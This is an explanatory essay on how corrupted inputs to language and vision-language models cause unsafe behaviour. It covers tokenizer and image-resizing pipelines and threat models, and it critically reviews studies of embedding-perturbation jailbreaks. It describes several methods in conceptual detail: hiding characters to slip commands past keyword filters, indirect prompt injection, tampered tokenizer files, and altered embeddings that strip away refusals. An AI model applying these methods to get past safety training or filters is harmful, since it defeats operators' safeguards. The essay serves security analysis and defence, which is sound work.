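# Corrupted inputs to AI models: how they cause unsafe behaviour, and how realistic the threat is in deployed systems

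## How an input reaches a model and where it can be corrupted

Input corruption is any change to an input, or to its encoded form, that makes an AI model receive something other than what its user meant or what a person looking at the input would see. The model may be a language model, which reads and writes text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. Both compute only on numbers, so other software must first convert each sentence or photograph into numbers. This step, called preprocessing, includes decoding files, resizing pictures, splitting text into pieces and looking those pieces up in tables. A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay fixed while people use it, but the model can still give an unsafe answer if something goes wrong in preprocessing.

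Some corruption is accidental, as when a user mistypes a word, dirt collects on a camera lens, a program reads a file with the wrong settings, or a memory chip flips a bit. Corruption is adversarial when somebody chose the change to produce a particular failure. The model may receive identical numbers in both cases, since an invisible character is encoded the same way whether a user copied it by mistake or an attacker planted it. But most accidental changes are harmless, while an attacker can keep trying until a change does damage. A low failure rate under random noise is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe against an attacker.

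### From a sentence to the first layer

Suppose an administrator types "deny all users" to an assistant that manages accounts. The text travels as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, the word "deny" is 100, 101, 110, 121, one byte per letter. Decoding turns the bytes back into Unicode characters. Unicode is a standard that gives each character in the world's scripts its own number, called a code point.

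This step is less simple than English letters make it look. The letter é can arrive as one code point or as a plain e followed by a separate accent, and a reader cannot tell which. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025), a paper on tokenizers that work on bytes, discusses such look-alikes as a security problem. It also repeats a warning from the Unicode standard that when a program silently drops bytes it cannot decode, the text on either side is joined and can take on a new meaning. If there is a bad byte in the middle of "deny", one program may drop it and pass on the whole word, while another may pass on two fragments with a replacement mark between them.

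A chat service then wraps the sentence in a template. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models anyone can download and run, describes a chat as a list of messages, each with the role "system" (for standing directions), "user" or "assistant". The template turns the list into a single sequence and inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Programming mistakes at this step can corrupt the input without any attacker. Two models that descend from the same base model may expect different control tokens, and using the wrong ones drastically reduces their performance. If a programmer forgets the token that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

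The text then goes to the tokenizer, the software and vocabulary file that turn text into token numbers and back. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* describes four stages: a normaliser tidies the raw text, a pre-tokenizer cuts it into rough words, a core algorithm cuts the words into smaller pieces and looks up their numbers, and a post-processor adds special tokens. Only the core algorithm is compulsory, according to Hugging Face's *Components*, so one tokenizer may merge the two forms of é while another keeps them separate. A popular core algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common words end up as one token and rare ones as several. Some tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values instead, since a list of all Unicode characters would have more than 130,000 entries. These tokenizers can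 encode any text, which is convenient but also means they don't reject any string, however odd.

A toy vocabulary with invented values illustrates the rest of the process. Each row contains a token number, the text it stands for, and its embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

| Token number | Text | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker: user's turn begins | (0.0, 1.0) |
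| 2 | marker: turn ends | (0.0, −1.0) |
| 3 | marker: assistant's turn begins | (1.0, 0.0) |
| 4 | deny | (−0.9, 0.2) |
| 5 | allow | (0.8, 0.3) |
| 6 | all | (0.1, 0.7) |
| 7 | users | (0.2, −0.6) |
| 8 | de | (0.3, 0.1) |
| 9 | ny | (−0.1, 0.4) |
| 10 | an invisible character | (0.0, 0.1) |

With its markers, the administrator's sentence becomes 1, 4, 6, 7, 2, 3. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives a real example from the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model, where "deny all unauthorized users" becomes 101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102, with 101 and 102 marking the beginning and end. The numbers are only labels, so the fact that 4 and 5 are neighbours in the toy table has no bearing on what "deny" and "allow" mean. Any meaning the words have for the model begins with the embeddings.

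The first layer multiplies the embeddings by weights and mixes the results across positions. For example, a single unit in this layer with the weights 2 and 1 computes 2 × (−0.9) + 1 × 0.2 = −1.6 for "deny" and 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.9 for "allow". Later layers use results like these and don't process the original letters.

Inserting the invisible character between "de" and "ny" doesn't change what appears on the screen, but the tokenizer no longer finds "deny" in the string, and the sequence becomes 1, 8, 10, 9, 6, 7, 2, 3. The unit now produces 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 where it previously produced −1.6. A real model has been trained on plenty of misspelt and broken text and may well recover the word, but how often it does so has to be tested by experiment.

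An input can also be corrupted without changing its text. Someone who can edit the vocabulary file can give "deny" the number that belongs to "allow", as NVIDIA's security researchers demonstrated. Someone who can write to the embeddings themselves can make an embedding perturbation, such as changing (−0.9, 0.2) to (−0.4, 0.2), which moves the unit's output from −1.6 to −0.6. No row of the table contains (−0.4, 0.2), so no typed sentence could produce it.

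### From an image to the same layer

An image file is compressed, so a decoder has to unpack it into a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Anthropic's *Vision*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, says that the model receives none of the file's metadata and only the first frame of an animation, so a person who watches the whole animation sees frames that the model does not.

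The software then resizes images that are too large for the model. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page scanned at 1075 by 1520 pixels. Claude models process images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, but models on Anthropic's standard tier accept at most 1,568. The service shrinks the page to 924 by 1307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels, then pads the bottom with a blank strip to reach a height of 1316, a multiple of 28. By default, it does this without telling the sender, but an optional setting rejects oversized images with an error message instead. Claude 4.7 and later models have a larger allowance and accept the same page at full size.

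OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the caller choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, an image of 2048 by 2048 pixels stays at full size by default but shrinks to 1600 by 1600 at "high" and 512 by 512 at "low". The image a model receives therefore depends on the vendor, the model and a detail setting that the person who took the picture probably doesn't know about.

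Shrinking an image can erase its content. For example, a four-by-four-pixel image whose rows alternate between white and black can be halved in width and height by averaging each two-by-two block. Every block becomes the same mid-grey, so the model receives a plain grey image instead of the stripes a person sees in the original. An image-scaling attack exploits this kind of loss with a picture that shows one thing at full size and another after automatic downscaling.

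The remaining steps are arithmetic. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), a paper on locating objects from verbal descriptions, gives a typical procedure for one of its models: dividing each pixel value by 255, subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed spread. A red value of 200 becomes 0.784 after the first division and 1.31 after the other two steps. Software that swapped the red and blue values would subtract the wrong average from each. This accidental corruption can be hard to spot because the picture on the user's screen still looks normal.

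Finally, the model cuts the grid into patches and turns each patch into a vector. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches. This gives 576 visual tokens, which a small network projects into the same space as the word embeddings. In a toy example, a patch has two white pixels (value 1) above two black ones (value 0). The first number in its vector is the patch's average brightness, and the second is the average brightness of the top row minus that of the bottom row. The patch becomes (0.5, 1.0), which can sit in the sequence next to (−0.9, 0.2), the vector for "deny".

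Unlike text tokens, image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, and this matters a great deal to attackers. Darkening a pixel slightly changes the resulting vector slightly, whereas changing a token replaces one row of the embedding table with another. Images are therefore well suited to gradual search. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly notes that gradient-based methods apply to images directly.

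### One input, several versions

A structural flaw comes from how the pipeline is built, so it recurs with inputs nobody has tried yet, whereas a developer may be able to train away a wrong answer to one odd input. Structural flaws most often arise because the person, the safety filter and the model work from different versions of the same input.

Suppose the operator in the administrator example has installed a filter that holds any request containing "deny" until a manager approves it, and someone inserts the invisible character into that word. The administrator still reads "deny all users", but the filter searches the raw string, finds no match and lets the request through. The model receives the pieces "de" and "ny" and, if it recovers the word, locks everybody out. Each component has worked as designed, and the same method would work with "delete" or "transfer". Stripping invisible characters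 from the filter's copy alone would let the filter find "deny" again, but the filter and the model would then have different texts. An order written entirely in invisible characters would be removed from the filter's copy and remain in the model's.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes this mismatch between the raw string and its tokenized form, and argues that filters which check token numbers or already normalised text can miss content they were meant to catch. Its experiments were text-only, with no tools attached and nothing executed, so they are evidence about whether the gap exists, not about what harm might follow. Many characters can be present in a string without appearing on screen. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file,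 and found that 130 left no visible trace, though it cautions that invisibility depends on the program displaying the text. Tokenizers generally still convert such characters into token numbers, and *Out of Sight* (2026) relies on this to protect web content from automated readers.

Two models can receive different versions of the same input even when nobody has hidden anything in it. In the object-locating system above, two models read the same instruction, but one accepts at most 512 text tokens and cuts longer texts from the left, while the other has room for 8,192 tokens, including images. If the instruction is 600 tokens long, the first model loses the opening 88, which may well contain the most important condition. Image inputs also differ between models. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) had to measure the number of visual tokens for every model it compared, because the same input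 size produces different counts in different models. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed products with millions of users and found that when models feed one another and one component fails to stop an invalid input, the later components work on data outside the range for which they are valid.

People have trouble noticing this corruption because they correct broken words without realizing it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a human reader takes in a situation and a speaker's intention, whereas tokenization only maps strings of characters to numbers.

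The chat template adds its own weakness because, according to *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), it does not strictly separate the control tokens that mark who is speaking from the tokens that carry what people write.

### Who can reach which point

Whether any of this is a threat depends on who can make the change. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can alter. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sorts published attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In the running example, an attacker might want the accounts locked, know that the filter matches whole words, and be able to edit a help page from which the administrator copies commands. The goal and the knowledge would be of little use without the ability to edit that page.

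An attacker may aim to make a system unusable, make it give wrong results or extract private information. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add the goal of bypassing the owner's restrictions. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, with full access to the model's internals, to black-box, with access only to its inputs and outputs. Keeping the preprocessing secret adds little protection. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) recovered patch sizes and resizing behaviour from commercial models' answers to simple counting questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish their resizing rules because developers need them.

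Capability is where laboratory work and practice part company most. The table gives the usual position; individual operators may be stricter or more careless.

| Point of corruption | Who can normally reach it | What it takes to affect somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Any user, in their own session | The victim has to paste or forward the text |
| Uploaded image | Any user, in their own session | The victim, or an automatic process, has to submit the image |
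| Web page or shared document | Its owner, and anyone who can post to it | The victim's assistant has to read it |
| Tokenizer file | The model's publisher, the operator, and anyone with write access to their files | Nothing more: the file serves every user of that copy |
| Embedding interface | Anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine; outsiders only where an operator accepts embeddings from them | The altered embeddings have to enter a system on which others rely |
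| Server memory | The operator, its hosting company, an intruder who has already broken in; hardware faults can also strike here | Nothing more, if the memory serves other users' requests |

Almost anyone can use the routes in the top half of the table, but attackers still have to get the corrupted input to a victim unless they only want the model to misbehave in their own session. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues observed that in many of the systems they examined, attackers could not alter pixels directly and would have had to project images or build physical objects. Upload buttons have since made it common for users to control the pixels in their own sessions, but controlling the pixels in someone else's session is still much harder.

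Corruption of the tokenizer file or the server's memory affects many people at once, but an attacker must first break in or have insider access, and could then do plenty of other harm. The tokenizer file deserves some extra care because the chat template usually comes with it. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that the template is an attribute of the tokenizer, so a single bad package can corrupt both the token numbers and the markers that show who is speaking. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity and excludes unintended design flaws, which may be why the research on attacks offers comparatively little on either.

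The choice of token numbers comes between typed text and the embedding interface. In a toy vocabulary, the word "deny" can be token 4, or token 8 followed by token 9, and both decode to the same letters. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) found that unusual splits can get past a model's safety training, and noted that a service that accepts only strings prevents users from choosing the split. *UTF-8 Plumbing* objects that look-alike characters could achieve the same effect through an ordinary text box. If so, accepting only strings blocks the cleanest form of the attack but still allows a messier one.

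Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what access their systems allow. The usual answers were that outsiders can query the model and see its outputs, or that they have no access at all. An experiment that assumes white-box access therefore gives the attacker more access than most attackers have, unless the target is an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can download.

### Corrupted form and malicious content

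A web page may contain, in plain view, an instruction for any AI assistant reading it to forward the user's email. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that a model will read. The text is encoded correctly and the model receives what the page shows, but it may obey the instruction. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which databases execute text that a visitor typed into a form.

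The split word "deny" is the opposite case. Its content is innocent, and only its form is wrong.

Hidden instructions can corrupt both the form and the content of an input. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether models would decode and follow instructions written in invisible characters inside harmless-looking questions. The invisible characters corrupt the form, because the person and the model no longer have the same text, and the instructions they hide are malicious content. One way to separate the two problems is to imagine the hidden text displayed in full on the user's screen. Any danger this would remove came from the form. If the model would still follow the planted instructions, the content was also a problem.

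Canonicalisation converts every equivalent form of an input to one standard form before anything checks or uses it. This can remove invisible characters and merge the two versions of é, but it does not stop a malicious sentence in plain English. If a figure for "prompt injection" counts visible and hidden instructions together, it does not measure how much of the danger comes from corrupted inputs.

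### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory and laboratory experiments can show that a failure exists and explain its cause. They usually assume the attacker has some access, so their results apply to a deployed system only to the extent that real attackers have that access too. Attack success rates need the same caution, because each is the share of test cases that met the experimenters' own definition of success.

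Tests on commercial products are run under whatever restrictions the operator has in place, but their results go out of date. OpenAI's documentation lists five groups of models that process images in patches, each with its own resizing limits, so an image built to exploit one group's limits may not work on another group.

A vulnerability report shows that software in use had a defect, and normally lists the affected versions and the access an attacker would need, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone exploited the defect. Records from deployed systems show that somebody tried an attack or that something broke. They are a poor guide to how often attacks happen, because an attack that nobody noticed isn't recorded. For example, NVIDIA warns that an operator who logs only the input and output text may be unable to reconstruct what a tampered-with tokenizer did.

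Surveys can show what access companies grant and what worries their staff, but respondents can report only the incidents they detected. Trials of defences show what a particular fix stops and how much it impairs ordinary use. Vassilev and colleagues caution that many protections for machine learning lack proof and are used because they appear to work. A defence tested only against attackers who were unaware of it has not been tested much.

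## Theory and laboratory experiments on altered embeddings

Several laboratory studies since 2024 report that altering embeddings makes safety-trained language models answer requests they would normally refuse, in some tests almost every time. Mathematical theory gives good reason to expect that tiny changes could do this. However, the experiments with the highest success rates mostly used larger changes, and their success was partly due to repeated attempts.

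### Why small coordinated changes add up

Take a score that measures how strongly a model leans towards refusing a request. Close to any particular input, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If δ₁ is the change to the first number and g₁ is the gradient there (the slope of the score with respect to that number), the first number contributes g₁δ₁. For an embedding with D numbers, or entries, the score changes by about

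g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Dδ_D.

Suppose each of the D entries moves up or down by the same small amount e. Someone who knows the sign of each gradient can choose the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way. The total effect is then D·e·g, where g is the average absolute gradient. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. The effect then averages zero, and its typical size is about √D·e·g.

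An embedding in Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 entries. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.1, the aligned change moves the score by 4096 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 4.1. The random change typically moves it by 64 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.064. Every entry has moved by the same amount in both cases, but the aligned effect is 64 times larger. (The exact ratio depends on how evenly the slopes are spread. If they follow a bell curve, it is about 51.)

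If the score is the logarithm of the odds of refusing, and the model starts with odds of 20 to 1, it refuses 95% of the time. The aligned change divides those odds by about 60, so the refusal rate falls to 25%. The random change typically moves the rate by about a third of a percentage point.

This is why an accident and an attack of the same size can have such different results. For random noise to have a typical effect of 4.1, each entry would have to move by 0.64 instead of 0.01. For noise to produce even half the aligned effect, three quarters of the 4,096 signs would have to fall the harmful way by chance. That is 32 standard deviations from the average and practically never happens.

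The advantage of aligned changes over random ones grows with the number of entries. Altering ten tokens at once lets an attacker change 40,960 entries, which raises the ratio to about 200. The advantage is small in the earlier two-entry toy model for the word "deny", where the unit had weights of 2 and 1. Moving both entries by 0.01 changes the unit's weighted sum by 0.03 if the changes are aligned and typically by 0.022 if they are random.

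The argument assumes that the attacker knows the slopes or can estimate them from many queries, and that the changes are small enough for the weighted sum to be a good approximation. It also assumes that accidental errors are random, so the √D rule does not apply to large, systematic errors, such as a bug that swaps two rows of the embedding table or multiplies every vector by the wrong factor.

### The empty space between tokens

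Typed text can produce only the embeddings stored as fixed rows in the embedding table. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a vocabulary as roughly 100,000 points in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. Nearly all points in that space correspond to no token, but the model will compute an answer from any of them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the gaps between token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. It defines the distance between two embeddings as the largest difference in any single entry. The closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, and the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. Changing every entry of a token's embedding by 0.01 would therefore leave it closer to the original than to any other token's embedding. Software that converted the altered embedding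 back to text would print the original word, even though the model had received a different vector.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested whether such small changes to embeddings matter in practice, though their aim was to make models safer. They adjusted each prompt's embeddings to lower the harm score that OpenAI's moderation service gave to the answer. The altered embeddings still decoded to the original words in all five models, which had between 1 billion and 20 billion parameters. On 2,000 prompts written to bypass safety training, the number of answers flagged as harmful fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 165 to 0 for Qwen3 14B and from 278 to 59 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B.

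For Llama, Saglam and Kalogerias also tried a rival defence that adds random noise to the embeddings and combines the results. It left 199 of the 218 harmful answers in place. This is consistent with the difference between aligned and random changes, but it isn't a clean test because they used the rival's published settings and did not match the size of the noise to the size of their own changes. Their own procedure also stopped as soon as an answer scored below a threshold, which makes its result look slightly better, although one or two adjustments were usually enough.

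They also tried adjusting embeddings to make answers more harmful, but failed to get meaningfully harmful output. They suggest that a safe model's answers already score so low for harm that small random probes don't reveal which changes would make them worse, and that safety training surrounds normal behaviour with a broad region in which the model keeps refusing. They give no figures for this attempt. An attacker who can compute gradients directly would avoid the problem with probes, but the failure still shows that a model is not necessarily easy to make more harmful with small changes just because small changes can make it safer.

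### The embedding threat model

The idea of attacking safety training through embeddings comes mainly from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), which developed a suggestion Schwinn and others had made the year before. Most earlier attacks on chat models searched for text, because the best-known services accept only text. Schwinn and colleagues studied open-weight models instead.

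The researchers did not change the model's weights or the wording of each request, but attached extra vectors tuned to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. They did not limit the size of these vectors because they wanted to know the worst that could happen. The results are therefore evidence about what full control of the embeddings can achieve, but not evidence that small changes are enough.

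With that control, the attack succeeded on every request for all five models in the main comparison, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them had extra training to resist attacks, called circuit breaking. The three text attacks that Schwinn and colleagues ran against the version of Llama 3 with this training all had a 0% success rate. The embedding attack took just over a second, whereas the text attacks took from three and a half minutes to more than half an hour.

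A single set of vectors could also work on requests outside those used to tune it. After tuning on half of a standard set of harmful requests, Schwinn and colleagues got harmful answers to 91.6% of the other half from Llama 2, and to more than 96% from the two hardened models. The answers remained fluent, but nobody checked whether they were correct, so confident but wrong instructions count as a success. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which is common in the field.

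The danger this attack adds depends on what the attacker could already do. Someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. When Schwinn and colleagues did this for comparison, fifty steps of retraining produced harmful answers to 88.8% of the unseen requests. The embedding attack reached that level in nine steps and used about a quarter of the memory, so it lets someone running the model on their own machine get the same result with less computing.

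### Altering the harmful word itself

Two studies from 2025 considered a different attacker, who publishes a tampered model for other people to download. The attacker would have to ship the model with altered code that changes the embeddings of particular words as they arrive. The studies share four authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

In *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first asked whether the embeddings of harmful words have something in common. They took 50 words, such as "bomb", that made Llama 2 refuse when inserted into "Write a tutorial on how to make a …", and 50, such as "cake", that did not. After compressing the embeddings to 50 dimensions, they found a flat boundary that separated the two groups with 97.5% accuracy.

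That accuracy means little unless it was measured on words left out of the classifier's training, and Zhang and colleagues don't say that it was. A flat boundary can perfectly divide 100 points in 50 dimensions about half the time even if the labels are random. A clustering method that used no labels and only three dimensions provides better evidence. It recovered most of the same division, scoring 0.813 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

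Zhang and colleagues then weakened the "harmful" part of each vector while trying to preserve the rest. The model still refused if they weakened it too little, and lost the subject of the request if they weakened it too much. In one example, it responded to a request about a bomb with an answer about Bombay Sapphire gin. At some levels in between, it answered the original request. Across five open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters and 520 harmful requests, they report an average attack success rate of 88.61%.

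Average accuracy fell by 5.63 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by 7.77 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemma 2's MMLU accuracy fell much further, from 72.01% to 56.95%. An operator who ran a routine benchmark before deploying that model would have a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong.

### From refusal to harm to nonsense

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Poisoning*, reported a higher success rate with a cruder alteration. They changed one entry in the embedding of the most dangerous word in a request. If the tokenizer had split the word, they changed the same entry in the embedding of each piece.

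The researchers first tested Llama 2 with ten harmful questions, increasing the change to the embeddings in very small steps and sorting the answers by hand. With little or no change, the model refused. As the change grew, some answers were harmful, some were harmful but slightly off the subject, and others lost part of the request. Asked how to blackmail somebody with deepfake videos, for example, the model explained how deepfakes are made and left out the blackmail. Larger changes destroyed the meaning, so that "torture" became "turtle", and eventually the model repeated itself or produced gibberish.

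Yuan and colleagues call this progression linear and predictable. The order of the regions does seem consistent, since they found it in both directions and in all ten entries they sampled. But the harmful answers were scattered through the middle region, so knowing where that region lies isn't enough to predict which change will produce one.

Yuan and colleagues propose that some entries carry the harmful intent that triggers a refusal while others carry the meaning, so a change can remove the intent and leave the meaning intact. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that entries picked at random had similar effects. For five of the six models in the main experiment, more than 70% of successful cases needed only one randomly chosen entry. A simpler possibility is that a large change to almost any entry damages the word that would have made the model refuse, and the model then infers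 the request from the rest of the sentence. Replacing the word with a blank or a random vector would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but they report no such test.

In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at several temperatures, using 150 harmful requests from two public collections. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

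| Model | Success, temperature 1 | Success, temperature 0 | Queries per case, temperature 1 | Average change, temperature 1 | Average change, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 86.99% | 16.78 | 2.35 | 17.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.32% | 62.33% | 12.38 | 0.12 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.97% | 71.68% | 36.14 | 34.51 | 41.37 |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.32% | 89.29% | 8.17 | 0.22 | 21.17 |
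| Gemma 7B | 82.67% | 62.14% | 166.99 | 45.48 | 15.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.32% | 93.88% | 9.62 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Average | 96.43% | 77.72% | 41.68 | | |

The headline figure of 96.43% is the average at temperature 1. Gemma was clearly the hardest target, at 82.67%, and needed about 167 queries per case, compared with an average of about 42. The paper gives conflicting values for two of these figures, with a caption listing the average as 96.10% and the text listing Gemma's query count as 184.61.

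More seriously, several of the percentages don't match any whole number of successes out of 150. For Qwen's 71.68% at temperature 0, the largest total up to 150 that fits is 113, with 81 successes. Some requests therefore seem to be missing from the calculation, and Yuan and colleagues don't say which. It would be reasonable to leave out requests that the unaltered model already answered, but leaving out runs that failed for some other reason would inflate the rate.

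### Whether the changes were imperceptible

Yuan and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible. This is true for users and for filters that read only text, because the text stays the same. But the changes look large compared with the embeddings themselves.

The paper doesn't give the normal size of an embedding entry in its six models, so the comparison has to use figures from elsewhere. In BERT-tiny, the median gap between a token and its nearest neighbour is 0.106 in the entry where they differ most. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, sampled distances between token embeddings in Gemma 2 9B and found that 99% were larger than 0.025. Models scale their embeddings differently, so neither number applies directly to the paper's six models. Still, the smallest average in the table, 0.12, is about the same as the BERT-tiny gap, and the largest,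 45.48, is several hundred times that.

Zhang and colleagues drew a boundary between harmful and harmless words in Llama 2's embedding space. Harmful words lay on average 0.133 from the boundary on one side and harmless words 0.110 on the other, which puts the two groups about 0.24 apart. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the average successful change on Llama 2 was 2.35 at temperature 1, roughly ten times that gap, and 17.04 at temperature 0, roughly seventy times. The two measurements run in different directions through the space, so only their lengths can be compared, but by that comparison even the smaller change is large.

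The derivation above explains why the changes had to be so big. Moving 4,096 entries by 0.01 each shifted the example score by 4.1. With the same slope of 0.1, a single entry would have to move by 41 to produce the same shift. Yuan and colleagues altered only one entry per token, so they gave up nearly all the benefit of coordinating small changes across many entries. Their experiment shows that crude damage to a key word can defeat a refusal, but it provides little support for the idea that many imperceptible changes can.

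Software could detect even a small change by comparing each embedding with the model's embedding table. An unaltered embedding exactly matches a row of the table, so any mismatch is suspicious. Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing each altered vector with the embedding of the nearest real token.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

All these attacks make many attempts and count as successful if one works. If an unaltered model gave a harmful answer to a request only 2% of the time, the chance of at least one such answer in 42 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁴², or 57%. At 5%, it would be 88%. A high success rate over dozens of attempts can therefore come from a model that rarely gives a harmful answer on any single attempt.

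Yuan and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to send the unaltered request the same number of times at the same temperature. Their figures suggest that it would matter. On Llama 3.1, the success rate drops from 99.32% to 62.33% when sampling is turned off, while the average size of the change to the embeddings rises from 0.12 to 2.74. The first size they tried was 0.1, so an average of 0.12 implies that most successes came at or near that size. Either a very small change was enough, or random sampling accounted for many of the successes.

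At temperature 0, an attack can't succeed through lucky sampling, though it can still succeed by chance when many different changes are tried. The 77.72% average at that setting is therefore better evidence that the alterations themselves have an effect. It is also more relevant to an attacker who wants to store a change in a tampered model and have it work later, because a change that succeeded once at temperature 1 might fail the next time. Yuan and colleagues don't say how often their successes could be repeated.

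The same issue affects the other studies. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's answer 20 times during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any of the 20 answers was harmful. Zhang and colleagues' success rate rose with the step limit, from 60.96% at 20 steps to 88.61% at the 50 they chose and 90.10% at 70.

One experiment, by Schwinn and colleagues, includes something close to the missing control. They took a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model correctly answered 3.6% of a set of questions about the books, and the best embedding attack raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. But when Schwinn's team left the embeddings unaltered, sampled 100 answers to each question and counted it as answered if any were right, the score was 27.8%, so repeated sampling alone accounted for most of the apparent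 recovery.

Whether it is fair to count repeated attempts depends on the attacker. Someone with a private copy of the model can try as often as they like and needs only one attempt to succeed, so a cumulative success rate reflects their chances well. It is much less useful for predicting what happens when a person sends a request once.

### How far the judges agree

There are too many answers to read by hand, so other models judge which ones are harmful. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, both to guide the search and to mark the final answers. A search that continues until GPT-4o judges an answer harmful will naturally do well when GPT-4o also does the marking. With other guides, the average success rate was 85.61% for DeepSeek-R1, 66.08% for a small Llama model, 36.00% for a list of keywords and 16.23% for a measure of sentence similarity. Part of this spread reflects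 real differences in how well the attack works, since a poor guide sends the search in the wrong direction. But this dependence on the guide means that the 88.61% success rate reflects both the altered embeddings and the help of a strong commercial model.

Yuan and colleagues checked answers against a list of refusal phrases and then with two classifiers. They put the false-positive rate of the last classifier, Llama Guard 3, at 4%. The search stops at the first answer marked harmful, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each answer checked. If ten harmless answers to one request reached this classifier and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about a third. The true figure is probably lower, because the earlier checks remove many answers and errors on similar answers tend to coincide. They don't report how often the classifiers agreed overall,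 but they say the two often disagreed on a request for tips on manipulating slot machines, with one marking the answers harmful and the other safe.

The effect of scoring is clearest when different groups run the same attack. Schwinn and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for their attack. When Yuan and colleagues ran it as a baseline on their six models and judged complete answers, its success rate averaged 56.89%. On Llama 2 the rate fell from nearly 100% to 74%, because the model often began by agreeing, as the attack required, but then produced nothing harmful. The two groups also used different requests and settings, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

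### Defences designed for text

Both 2025 studies tested their attacks against defences that other researchers had designed for text. SmoothLLM scrambles characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Enhanced safety fine-tuning adds a few hundred examples of safe behaviour to a model's training. The table gives the success rates that Yuan and colleagues measured.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Enhanced safety fine-tuning |
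|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 94.00% | 97.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.32% | 100% | 45.33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.97% | 90.67% | 52.67% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.32% | 99.33% | 96.00% |
| Gemma 7B | 82.67% | 100% | 73.33% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.32% | 100% | 98.67% |
| Average | 96.43% | 97.33% | 77.22% |

Gemma appeared easier to attack with SmoothLLM because of how the defence was tested. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt, and Yuan and colleagues searched for a working change on each copy separately, which gave the attack many more chances. Zhang and colleagues found that SmoothLLM reduced their average attack success rate from 88.61% to 60.15%. The extra safety training more than halved the success rate on Llama 3.1 and nearly halved it on Qwen, but barely affected three of the other models. It used only 300 examples, none with altered embeddings, so the result is weak evidence of what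 training aimed at this attack could achieve.

The most effective defence Zhang and colleagues tested was a third method, which places a specially tuned piece of text in front of every prompt. It cut their attack's average success rate to 49.08%. A defence can evidently help without changing the altered vectors, perhaps because the added text makes the model more cautious about the whole request.

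### Independent tests, larger models and closed models

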